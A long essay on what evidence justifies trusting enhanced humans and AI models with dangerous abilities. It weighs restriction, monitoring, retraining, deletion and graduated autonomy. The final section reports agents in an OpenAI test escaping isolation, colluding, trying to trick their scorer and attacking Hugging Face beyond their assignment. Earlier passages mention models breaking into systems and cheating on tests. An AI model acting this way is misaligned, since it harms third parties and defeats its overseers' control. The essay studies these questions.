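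Research on very intelligent people offers little reassurance about how they behave. J. C. Oleson surveyed several hundred adults with very high IQs, who reported somewhat more offending than a comparison group, though both groups were volunteers. An American psychologist tested 21 of the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg and found an average IQ of 128.

These studies compare people who had always differed in intelligence, mostly within the ordinary range, and they mostly cover assaults and behavior in laboratory games. None followed people after a treatment raised their intelligence. Extending the trend to someone whose IQ has risen 45 points, and to an act that almost nobody commits, is close to guesswork.

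A gain in intelligence could make a person more dangerous even if it made her much less likely to attempt a mass attack. Suppose every 15 IQ points halved the chance of an attempt, which is a larger effect than any study has shown. A gain of 45 points would cut that chance to an eighth. If the same gain raised her chance of success from 1% to 20%, the expected harm would still be two and a half times as great as before.

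### Whether values would survive

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an enhanced person's motives stay roughly the same. That is likely for small gains. People who sleep better or drink coffee think more clearly and still want the same things.

Growing up is the closest common experience to a large gain in ability. Bostrom and Ord mention it to calm the fear that radical enhancement would replace one person with another, since a child's mind changes enormously and nobody thinks growing up is bad for the child. The comparison works well against that fear, but it is more worrying as a guide to safety, because few adults have the values they had at five, and parents often can't predict which ones will last. Children also change slowly, among adults who are stronger and know more than they do, while the first strongly enhanced adult would have nobody in that role.

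Medicine offers more direct evidence that a treatment can change what people want. Dopamine agonists are given to people with Parkinson's disease to help them move. They imitate dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses in both movement and motivation. In a study of about 3,000 patients published in 2010, 17% of those taking the drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the other patients. Methylphenidate also acts on dopamine, but at ordinary doses it seems to cause such problems much less often.

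A treatment that changed none of a person's motives could still change their behaviour by giving them new choices. Before her treatment, the biologist never had to decide whether to design a pandemic pathogen, because she couldn't have done it. Her twenty years of honesty show how she acts when the worst she can do is steal equipment. AI developers have the same problem whenever a new model can do something earlier models couldn't.

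### Evolved aggression and trained benevolence

Some people would start with more trust in machines, because humans descend from ancestors who fought over food, mates and territory. Persson and Savulescu think evolution gave people a sense of justice mainly for members of their own group. They cite estimates that one in three young men in pre-industrial societies died in fights with other men, and that two in five men among the Yanomamo, an Amazonian people, had taken part in a killing. Anthropologists dispute how typical such figures are.

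Unlike people, an AI model did not inherit its traits from ancestors who won fights. Its developers decide what to reward, and they can examine and retrain it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI should be easier to control than people, because developers can see and change everything inside a model, while parents can only influence a child from outside.

That advantage is real, but developers don't yet know how to make full use of it. The Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems, for instance, had received training meant to prevent this. A model also learns from human writing, which contains plenty of aggression, and rewards in training can give it habits nobody chose, such as cheating on tests.

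About 6 people in 100,000 now die by homicide each year, or roughly 0.4% over a 70-year life. If the figures for earlier societies where one in three died violently are even roughly right, the difference must come mostly from courts, police, trade and upbringing, because human genes have hardly changed since then. Modern people therefore earned their good record while living among others who could catch them, so it is weak evidence of how someone clever enough never to be caught would behave. Much the same is true of an AI model whose good record comes from work that people checked.

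People start with more trust because their faults are familiar, not because they are gentler. Criminologists can say roughly how often people kill, who is most likely to, and what reduces it. Nobody has comparable figures for a new kind of AI model given real power.

### What may count as evidence

Familiarity can go into a neutral standard as a number. Let d be the examiner's doubt, meaning the probability that a mind's motives differ in some important way from those of the people whose record is known. Then

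attack rate = (1 − d) × known rate + d × rate for unfamiliar minds

To use invented numbers, suppose one in 10 million ordinary experts attempts an attack each year, and the examiner fears that one in 10,000 unfamiliar minds would.

| Mind | Doubt (d) | Expected attack rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virologist | 0% | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Virologist after a mild, well-studied treatment | 1% | about 1 in 900,000 |
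| First person to have strong enhancement | 50% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| New kind of AI model | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

Under the formula, one percent of doubt about the mildly treated virologist makes her eleven times as dangerous as her untreated colleague, and the first strongly enhanced person is much closer to the AI model than to either of them. The result depends on how closely a mind's psychology matches one whose record is known, not on its species.

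Shared psychology is thus legitimate evidence of trustworthiness, as long as it really is shared. An accurate emulation of a respected surgeon's brain would have human psychology from the first day, without being a biological human. A child edited as an embryo to feel less empathy would lack part of that psychology, despite being human. An examiner who went by species would misjudge both. Species is still a useful shortcut for ordinary people, because nearly all of them have the usual motives and nobody could examine eight billion people individually. The shortcut stops working when a treatment gives reason to doubt that a person has those motives.

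A track record is evidence too, and it can make up for an unfamiliar psychology. It counts for more if the mind could have done harm, had something to gain from it and didn't know that anyone was watching. The record of earlier models trained in a similar way is also some evidence about a new model, much as a drug's effects on earlier patients are evidence about its effects on the next one. That evidence weakens as the new model's abilities or training differ more from those of the earlier models.

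Who starts with more trust can change as records accumulate. Suppose an AI model had worked in hospitals and laboratories for ten years and had never taken the real chances it had to do harm, while the clinic had just treated its first client. If their abilities and access were equal, the examiner would have to start with more trust in the AI model.

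## What may be demanded of a mind that does not pass

Suppose a new AI model and the clinic's first client have both failed. Each could design a pandemic pathogen, and the examiners cannot show that either is safe enough. The developer can delay, monitor, retrain, withdraw or delete the model, or restrict access to it, and few people would think the model had a right to object. The client has broken no law, so a regulator who tried to take the same measures against her would soon face legal action.

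### Six responses and their human counterparts

| Response | For an AI model | Lawful human counterpart | A version that would violate her rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold back release until safeguards work | Refuse to approve the treatment, or make her wait for a professional licence | Forbid her to study |
| Restricted access | Serve only vetted users and block some requests | Keep her out of pathogen laboratories | Confine her to her home |
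| Monitoring | Log and read its work | Supervised practice, with records of laboratory work | Scan her brain for suspicious thoughts |
| Retraining | Change its weights | Courses or therapy that she agrees to | Force drugs on her that alter her motives |
| Withdrawal | Stop running it for users | Suspend her licence | Detain her indefinitely |
| Deletion | Destroy its weights | None | Kill her, or erase what she knows |

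Most of the lawful counterparts restrict particular kinds of work. A medical board can require a doctor to practise under supervision, and the FBI check already keeps some people away from dangerous pathogens. Both restrictions can apply to people who have committed no crime. The biologist's case would still be unusual, because licensing authorities have rarely excluded people for being too skilled.

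Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, on models that could help with biological weapons, and it exempts some trusted users. It recommends dividing up the work and reviewing code when AI systems work inside a company, so that no system gets too many chances for sabotage. A laboratory can treat people in much the same way by locking its freezers and having a colleague check a biologist's orders.

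The biologist's work at a desk is harder to restrict, because the dangerous step may happen in her head. American law comes closest to restricting such work for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act makes weapon designs secret even if a private citizen works them out without seeing classified documents. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case six months later. The Act limits what people may tell others but leaves them free to think. A similar rule for pathogens could cover the biologist and every equally able colleague, though it would hamper vaccine research, which depends on publishing.

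International law protects thought more strictly than movement. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict movement to protect public health, but it allows no restriction on thought itself. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote that the right protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, being punished for them or having them impermissibly altered. AI developers routinely read a model's reasoning, penalise some of it in training and alter the rest.

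Governments also tend to protect people's bodies more than their liberty. Douglas, Pugh and Forsberg (2020), in *Compulsory treatment or vaccination versus quarantine*, noted that Britain's emergency Covid law let officials detain people who might infect others, but that the recent legal changes did not authorise compulsory treatment or vaccination. This priority is debatable for vaccines, since an injection takes a minute and detention can last weeks. It is easier to defend for a drug that changes someone's motives, because the drug would interfere with both her body and her thoughts.

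### Choosing who may use Mythos Preview

A developer can avoid most of these problems by restricting who can use a model. The people excluded would not lose any access they already had.

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic withheld it from the public and offered it to organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, these were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports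 that the company later invited about 150 more organisations.

Anthropic decided who could pass this gate by choosing organisations according to the software they look after, and presumably left them to choose trustworthy engineers. This resembles licensing, except that a company decides who gets a licence. Giving defenders a head start makes sense, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has already been fixed. But a head start for some of the world's largest firms is also a commercial advantage, and an independent security researcher might reasonably ask why she was considered less trustworthy than JPMorganChase.

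*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI also promoted safety worries while withholding a model. It released the full model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The comparison is a fair warning that a restriction can also serve as publicity. But the danger was less speculative this time, because Mythos Preview had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about.

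The clinic could copy the arrangement by treating only virologists who work on vaccines. But Anthropic can close an engineer's account the day he resigns, whereas a virologist who resigns keeps the effects of a permanent treatment. The arrangement would suit a short-acting drug better, because a laboratory could hand out one dose per shift.

### Refusing beforehand and restricting afterwards

If a regulator refuses to approve the treatment, the biologist goes without an improvement she wanted, and other people go without whatever it would have helped her discover, but she keeps her job, her colleagues and her reputation. Regulators already refuse drugs for reasons less serious than a possible pandemic. If the regulator instead approves the treatment and restricts her afterwards, it takes away work she can already do and marks her as dangerous. A standard can therefore demand much stronger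 evidence of safety from the clinic before treatment than it could demand from her afterwards.

An adult can also accept conditions in advance. She might agree to stay out of pathogen laboratories for five years, or to let a colleague check her DNA orders, much as pilots accept regular medical examinations. Her agreement makes the conditions fairer, but courts don't enforce contracts in which people sign away their liberty. She would also be agreeing on behalf of a future self with a rather different mind, who may find the terms foolish. And once a permanent treatment is complete, the clinic can no longer enforce the conditions by threatening to stop it.

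Developers who plan to publish a model's weights have the same reason to act early.

### The person selected as an embryo

A woman whose parents chose her as an embryo never applied for anything and never agreed to any conditions. Before her birth, a regulator had a good deal of freedom. If it had forbidden the selection, her parents would have had a different child, and nobody would exist who could complain of being worse off. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, uses this kind of case, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, to show that reasons for preferring one possible child to another needn't be reasons for that child's sake. (Editing is different, because the same embryo can grow up with or without the edit.)

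Once she exists, any restriction falls on her. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, similarly distinguishes potential from actual beings. He thinks the interests of existing people should guide the creation of new beings, and that nobody should create beings likely to harm those interests. He also holds creators responsible for a being's actions to the extent that they control what sort of being they create. That is a sensible rule for an AI developer, who decides what to reward in training. Under the same rule, her parents bear little blame, because they may have raised her expected IQ by a few points but had no say in whether she would turn out honest.

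A rule that singled her out would also be hard to justify, because an unedited embryo has a genome that the same parents could have produced by chance. If she is dangerous because of what she can do, an equally able woman whose parents did not select an embryo is just as dangerous, and the rule has to cover both women.

A register of selected children might create the danger it was meant to detect. In *Infection control for third-party benefit*, Douglas (2019) cites a worry that biological crime prevention may lead children who learn they are high-risk to see themselves as "born criminals" and behave accordingly. A talented child who grew up under suspicion because of her embryo score would have a grievance. Regulators would do better to set limits on the clinics than to monitor the children.

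### Restricting people who have done no wrong

States usually lock adults up because they have committed a crime or are ill. Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, asks why citizens who accept many limits on liberty for the common good are so frightened of letting the state confine people merely for being dangerous. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the US Supreme Court limited such confinement, ruling that a state could not keep a man in a psychiatric hospital for being dangerous once he was no longer mentally ill.

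Quarantine is the main exception. *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* (Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues, 2017) describes how Sierra Leone quarantined a village of 1,000 people for three weeks during the 2014–15 Ebola outbreak, after one woman died there. The villagers had done nothing wrong, and any one of them might have been healthy. Philosophers mostly accept quarantine, but they are much more critical of preventive detention, in which a state keeps offenders locked up after they have served the punishment they deserve.

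In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019), Thomas Douglas examines six reasons for thinking that preventive detention is always worse than quarantine in some respect, and rejects them all. Some apply only in certain cases. Detention may carry more stigma, for instance, but some diseases, such as HIV, are stigmatized too. Another reason is that the offender no longer deserves confinement, but people in quarantine don't deserve theirs either.

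The argument about respect matters most for the biologist. A carrier can spread an infection without choosing to, but a crime requires a choice. Confining someone because of what she might choose seems to treat her as a dangerous animal rather than as someone we could try to reason with. Douglas finds it hard to state this objection in a way that condemns detention but not ordinary precautions. Barriers down the middle of a highway restrain drivers just as they would restrain animals, and no driver feels insulted. A tax office that watches the very rich more closely is predicting that they will behave worse than other people, and that doesn't seem disrespectful either.

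Douglas shows that detention isn't always worse than quarantine, but he leaves open whether it usually is. Still, his examples suggest how to restrict the biologist without insulting her. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons applies to every officer, so it doesn't imply that any particular officer is untrustworthy. A rule for everyone able to design a pandemic pathogen wouldn't single her out either.

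It is also unclear whether the biologist has done anything to anybody. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire. Bowen argues that the risk did not itself harm the housemate, though what the woman did still matters morally. If he is right, anyone who thinks the state may restrict only harmful conduct needs another reason to stop the woman, and an even stronger one to stop the biologist, who is able to cause harm but has not acted on that ability.

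Calculating expected harm does not protect the first person to have strong enhancement from confinement. The invented figure for her yearly attack rate is 1 in 20,000. If an attack has a 20% chance of success and a success kills 100,000 people, she adds one expected death a year, and a regulator who counted only deaths would lock her up for life. If the examiner gave her the ordinary expert's rate of 1 in 10 million, she would add 0.002 expected deaths a year, and it would take 500 years of confinement to save one life. The difference comes entirely from the examiner's doubt about her, which is a guess.

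### The conditions for restricting her

Public health ethics has a fairly settled list of conditions for such cases. Selgelid, in *Gain-of-Function Research*, collects several from earlier frameworks. The danger must be severe, and the state needs evidence that the measure will work. Officials must use the least restrictive measure, apply it without discrimination, keep the burden light and compensate the people they confine. *COVID-19 and the ethics of quarantine* adds Ross Upshur's condition that the state must decide openly and involve the people affected.

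A pandemic is severe, but it is less clear that restricting the biologist would prevent one. Keeping her out of laboratories achieves little if she can order what she needs by post, so better screening of DNA orders might protect people more while restricting her less.

*Good reasons to vaccinate* points out that "least restrictive" is a weak test, because it only helps choose between measures that protect people equally well. When a harsher measure protects them better, the question is whether the extra safety justifies the extra coercion. Suppose that keeping the biologist away from pathogens cuts her chance of success from 20% to 2%. The deaths she is expected to cause fall from 1 a year to 0.1, so confining her would prevent only another 0.1 a year. A regulator who compared confinement with doing nothing would overstate its benefit tenfold.

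The European Court of Human Rights enforced a similar requirement in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005). Sweden had kept an isolation order on a man with HIV for almost seven years, and he spent about a year and a half of that time in hospital against his will. The court found that this violated his right to liberty, partly because isolation had not been the last resort.

Douglas adds that officials should try voluntary measures first, since someone who refuses an easy and harmless precaution bears some of the blame for the danger that remains. Douglas also recommends assessing people as individually as possible. In 1900 a federal court in California rejected a plague quarantine of more than 10,000 San Francisco residents, partly because it was too broad. Officials had also enforced it selectively against Chinese residents. By the same reasoning, a regulator worried about the clinic's virologists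 shouldn't restrict its accountants.

Compensation can change whether the biologist has a duty to comply. Giubilini and colleagues start from the duty of easy rescue, which requires people to prevent great harm to others when doing so is only a small burden. Quarantine is often a large one. In Liberia, many families quarantined during the Ebola outbreak received no food supplies. If the state makes confinement easy to bear, people have a duty to accept it, and the state has a stronger case for enforcing it. For the biologist, that might mean full pay and a good post in another field for as long as the restriction lasts. The expense would also give the regulator a reason to restrict as few people as possible.

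Regular review matters more for her than for a quarantined traveller, because her ability may last for life, while the traveller's danger passes in a few weeks. An independent tribunal should therefore ask every year whether new vaccines have made her knowledge less dangerous and whether her record has reduced the doubt about her. The state should have to prove its case each time, so that the restriction isn't renewed out of habit.

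### Compulsory moral enhancement

Developers usually respond to a badly behaved model by retraining it. Some philosophers have considered the human counterpart, compulsory moral enhancement, because they fear that a few people could destroy everything. Harris interprets Persson and Savulescu as wanting to make moral enhancement "comprehensively mandatory".

Vojin Rakić replies that compulsion would itself be a form of ultimate harm, because it might deprive humanity of its capacity for morality. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* reports his view that people should take such treatments voluntarily. Comparing compulsion to the end of worthwhile life seems exaggerated, since people made kinder against their will could still love their children and enjoy music. But anyone planning an attack is unlikely to sign up for a voluntary programme.

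Crutchfield argues that a compulsory programme should be covert. That would break the condition that the state decide openly, and nobody could appeal against a treatment they didn't know about. Crutchfield also argues that moral enhancement can disrupt someone's psychology so much that it changes their personal identity. If so, forcing it on the biologist could replace her with someone else, which is uncomfortably close to deletion.

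According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, stimulation is likely to affect only specific capacities that contribute to moral behaviour, and not always in the desired direction. For example, more empathy might make people kinder to their own group and harsher towards outsiders. Compulsory treatment would therefore fail the requirement of evidence, so there would be no need to weigh it against freedom of thought.

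If a reliable treatment existed, a regulator could offer the biologist a choice between taking it and staying away from pathogens. This would put pressure on her, but she could refuse the treatment, keep her mind as it is, and still have most of her career.

### Whether the difference rests on moral standing

Developers may retrain a model without its consent because nearly everyone assumes that it has no moral status. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss two common grounds for moral status: sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, and sapience, a set of abilities that includes self-awareness and responding to reasons. On a common view, a mouse has some moral status because it can suffer, and a normal adult human has more because she is also sapient.

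Bostrom and Yudkowsky then propose two principles. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. They compare rejecting this principle to racism, because they think a being's material matters no more than skin colour. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, the same is true of two beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Most people already accept this for humans. Even opponents of cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby.

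The principles cover an accurate emulation of a human brain, provided it has the same experience as the original, and they cover the woman selected as an embryo. They do not imply that a computer could be conscious, and they don't settle the status of a chatbot, which functions quite differently from any human. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues more broadly that anyone who gives two beings different moral consideration must point to a relevant difference between them. Anyone who denies an AI system consideration must therefore point to such a difference, but being unable to feel anything would count as one.

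A being's origin can still affect who has duties to it. Parents have duties to their own child that they don't have to another child, even an identical one, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the creators of an AI system with moral status may have similar duties to it.

Equal status doesn't always require identical rules. Human societies let people have as many children as they like, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that this would not work for a mind that can copy itself in minutes. Similarly, if an emulated brain ran a thousand times faster than a biological one, a three-week quarantine would last more than 57 years for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest counting the time a mind experiences. An examiner could also pause the emulation so that it experienced no time, which is impossible for a quarantined traveller.

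### Whether enhancement could raise standing

If moral status depends on mental capacities, enough enhancement might raise a person's status above the ordinary human level. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts this. He treats personhood as a threshold that someone crosses by being able to reason about what to do and to hold others accountable. People above it have equal status even though they differ widely in how well they reason, so an enhanced person would have the same status as any other person.

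McMahan thinks a second threshold is possible. Most people would accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to save enough others, say a thousand. He then imagines "supra-persons", whose minds are further above ours than ours are above those of the highest animals. Sacrificing one of them might be justified only if it saved at least 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our present capacities wouldn't be enough to cross this threshold. But a new capacity might be, such as experiencing another person's mental states directly while reflecting on them. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing.

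In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) defends this possibility by comparing moral status to class placement at a language school. The school puts students of varying ability in the same intermediate class but puts a much better student in the advanced one. Moral status might likewise depend only on very large differences, not the ordinary ones between people. Agar argues that nobody can describe the higher status, because anyone who fully understood the reasoning it requires would already have it. He concludes that creating beings with this status would be wrong, since they might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit.

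Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that beings with higher moral status than people are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. Agar infers that they would leave people worse off because humans leave monkeys worse off. Douglas replies that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that the new beings would treat people only in justified ways. He adds that even if people lost out, the new beings' lives might be rich enough to justify creating them. Douglas is probably right that this is possible in principle, but a regulator acting for the people who already exist would still have good reason to refuse to allow it.

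The clinic's client has the same standing as everyone else, because her gain of 45 IQ points is tiny compared with the gap McMahan describes. Giving a far more capable mind higher standing would undermine the gate, because the minds most able to do harm would also be the hardest to restrict. Agar thinks people should sometimes defer to cleverer beings about moral status, provided those beings are sincere. The examiners failed the mind partly because they couldn't tell whether it was sincere. A safety standard should therefore give a mind no extra protection based on a claim to higher standing that nobody can check independently.

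### If some AI systems have standing

Bostrom and Yudkowsky reported wide agreement that the AI systems of their time had no moral status, but that agreement has since weakened. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that some AI systems may realistically become conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their models for signs of either. Anthropic treats the moral status of its models as an open question. In 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, and it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, with few exceptions.

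Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that there was no evidence of consciousness in current models and that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would start demanding rights for it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI systems legal personhood. Asking models whether they are conscious doesn't settle the question, since they learned to talk about feelings from human writing and developers can train them to claim or deny feelings.

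The possibility that a model has moral standing would change some responses much more than others. Postponing a model's training wrongs nobody, because the model doesn't exist yet. Limiting who may use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, restricts the users and takes little from the model. Even a model with full human standing would have no right to be released to millions of people, just as the biologist has no right to enter a pathogen laboratory. Monitoring such a model would need a justification, but the ability to sabotage its successor's training would be a strong one.

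Retraining would become much harder to defend, because it would be compulsory moral enhancement for a being that might object. Developers would have a reason to shape a model's character as early as possible, before there is anyone whose settled values they would override. If they had to correct a finished model, they could save the old version first. Nobody can save a copy of a person before giving her a drug, so retraining a model might be acceptable even where forced treatment of a human would not.

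Withdrawal would be less serious for a model than indefinite detention is for a person, provided the developer keeps the weights. A stored model experiences nothing, as far as anyone knows, and the developer can restart it if a later review finds it safe.

Deletion would be the hardest demand to justify, because storage is cheap. A model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which costs about $1,000 a year to store at ordinary cloud prices. Even a small chance that the model has standing is a good reason to pay that. The main argument for deletion is that someone might steal the stored weights and run the model without safeguards. Before deleting a model that might have interests of its own, a developer would have to show that it couldn't protect the weights by means such as encrypting the file and keeping it offline.

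## Granting autonomy by degrees

An AI model in storage harms nobody, however capable it is, because nobody lets it act. Permission to become more capable is therefore separate from permission to act without supervision. Hospitals have long made this distinction. A medical student may learn as much surgery as she can, but senior doctors decide when she operates alone.

The clinic's treatment is permanent, so once the biologist has had it, a regulator can only limit what she does. A developer can train a very capable model and give it almost no freedom for as long as the developer chooses. Ability still matters, because a capable enough mind may evade its supervisors, and anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without supervision.

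### Five levels for AI agents

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it take actions, such as browsing the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its designers let it work without the user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
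| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read logs or switch it off |

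Suppose a user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At Level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms. At Level 4, the agent picks its own datasets and interrupts the user only to ask for a password or confirm the report's format. The model and its tools are the same in both cases.

Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels, traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. Some recent scales tie autonomy to ability. Morris and colleagues, whose scale *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes, expect higher levels of autonomy as AI becomes more general. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a developer's choice, which suits a safety gate better because nothing would be left to decide after training if autonomy came automatically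 with ability.

Autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger. An agent that can use only a calculator may safely run all year without supervision, while one with access to a company's bank account may need approval for every payment. A gate therefore has to set both what a person or AI system can access and how closely someone supervises them.

To enforce the levels, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or METR, a working agent and a written case that it will not act above a certain level. The body would run its own tests and certify the highest level allowed. A change to the model, its tools or its surroundings could void the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again.

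Their suggested test for an agent's level is less suitable for safety. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it a little more help each round until it reaches that rate, and the least help it needed determines its level. An agent that never needs help is therefore rated Level 5, even if it succeeds by cheating. Hospital supervisors, by contrast, would worry about a trainee who never asked for help.

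### Learner drivers and trainee doctors

Graduated driver licensing, which New Zealand introduced in 1987, lifts restrictions on young drivers in stages. In California, a teenager must hold a learner's permit for at least six months, practise for 50 hours with an adult and pass a driving test. For the next year she may drive alone, but not between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., and not with passengers under 20 unless an older driver is in the car. These restrictions end after that year or when she turns 18.

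Graduated driver licensing reduces crashes among the youngest drivers. A 2011 Cochrane review by Kelly Russell and colleagues found that crash rates among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, and injury crashes by 21%. Much of the benefit probably comes from keeping beginners out of the riskiest situations, such as driving late at night.

Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall compared fatal crashes across American states and found that the strictest graduated licensing schemes were associated with 26% fewer among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. One possible reason is that most states exempt 18-year-olds, so some teenagers wait until then to get a licence and start driving with no supervised practice. Staged approval for AI systems or human enhancement could fail in the same way if applicants could skip the early stages by waiting.

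A licence is also easy to lose. British drivers lose theirs if they collect six penalty points within two years of passing the test, and using a phone at the wheel once is enough to do that. They then have to start again as learners.

Medical training grants autonomy one task at a time. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed dividing a doctor's work into activities that supervisors can entrust to a trainee separately, such as inserting a chest drain. The trainee first only watches an activity, then does it with a supervisor in the room, later with one a few minutes away, and eventually unsupervised. At the top level she supervises others. A trainee may insert chest drains unsupervised while still only watching heart surgery.

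Several supervisors watch her over months before she moves up. They consider her skill, but also whether she is honest, reliable and aware of her limits. If she hides a mistake or stops asking for help when she needs it, they can move her back a level. Researchers have measured the system's effect on patients much less well than the effect of graduated driving licences on crashes, so the case for it rests mostly on common sense.

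Dividing the work by task would suit both the biologist and a model. A laboratory could let either analyse data alone while a colleague still approved every DNA order.

### What a failure-free record proves

Suppose an AI agent has placed 3,000 DNA orders for a laboratory, a colleague has checked each one, and none was bad. The laboratory now wants to drop the checks.

If each order has a chance p of being bad, the chance of n good orders in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

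(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, the same 3/n that limits what failed ability tests can prove. After 3,000 good orders, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than one order in 1,000 is bad. At 3,000 orders a year, that could still mean three bad ones.

The checks probably cost more than they save if a bad order wastes $200, but three bad orders a year is far too many if a bad order supplies part of a dangerous virus. The agent would need 30 million good orders to show that its rate of bad orders was below one in 10 million, which would take this laboratory 10,000 years.

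Self-driving cars also need a very long record to demonstrate their safety. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A Californian teenager needs 50 hours of supervised practice to get a license, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. By the rule of three, driving that far without a death can't rule out a rate of one death every 500 miles at the same confidence level.

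California lets a teenager drive after 50 hours of supervised practice because it knows how millions of other teenagers have driven. Her own record contributes very little. No such evidence exists for a new kind of model or for the first person to have strong enhancement, so the same 50 hours would justify much less autonomy for them.

The rule also assumes that future orders will be like past ones. Suppose one order in 100,000 gives the agent a real opportunity to gain something by misbehaving. The chance that its first 3,000 orders included such an opportunity is about 3%, so a perfect record on them would be little evidence of how it behaves when tempted, just as a driver's clean record in daylight is poor evidence of how they drive at night.

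Granting autonomy by degrees is still useful, provided each step limits the worst possible outcome. The laboratory could first let the agent place unsupervised orders from a list of harmless sequences, so that no mistake could start a pandemic. A good record with that list would justify adding more harmless sequences to it, but could never justify removing the check on dangerous ones.

### Copies, updates and enhanced people

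A model can build up a record much faster than a person because its copies share one, while a biologist's record covers only her own work. If a thousand copies each place 30 good orders, the developer has 30,000 trials and an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 10,000. Pooling the trials is fair if the copies have the same weights, instructions and tools, and if their failures are independent.

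After an update, the 30,000 orders placed by the old version are still evidence about the new one, but weaker evidence. Medical statisticians who use patients from an earlier trial sometimes count each old patient as a fraction of a new one. If the laboratory counts each old order as a tenth of a new one, the new version starts with the equivalent of 3,000 orders, and its upper bound rises to one in 1,000.

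The biologist's record needs the same discount after her treatment. If she had placed 3,000 good orders before it, counting each as a tenth leaves the equivalent of 300, which gives an upper bound of 1%. She keeps her memories, friends and reputation, which are reasons to count more of her record than of an updated model's. But for both her and the model, a record from before the change is poor evidence about abilities gained since.

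The fraction of the old record that still counts should depend on how large the change was and on what happened after similar changes. Nobody can calculate it from the old record. If a hundred people had already had the treatment and behaved as before, the next client could keep most of her record. A developer with a long history of harmless updates could make the same argument for a minor update. After a large change, the sensible course in either case is to go back a level and earn the higher level again, as some doctors do when they return from a long absence.

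### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models.

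The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assignment. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and one agent assigned work to hundreds of others.

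OpenAI had let these agents work with little supervision because it thought they were isolated. A good record from isolated work wouldn't have shown how they would act once the isolation failed. The agents' perseverance also did harm. An employee with an impossible task can tell her manager, but a Level 5 agent, by definition, has no way to involve its user. For tasks that may be faulty, an agent that can stop and report the problem is safer than one that must keep trying.

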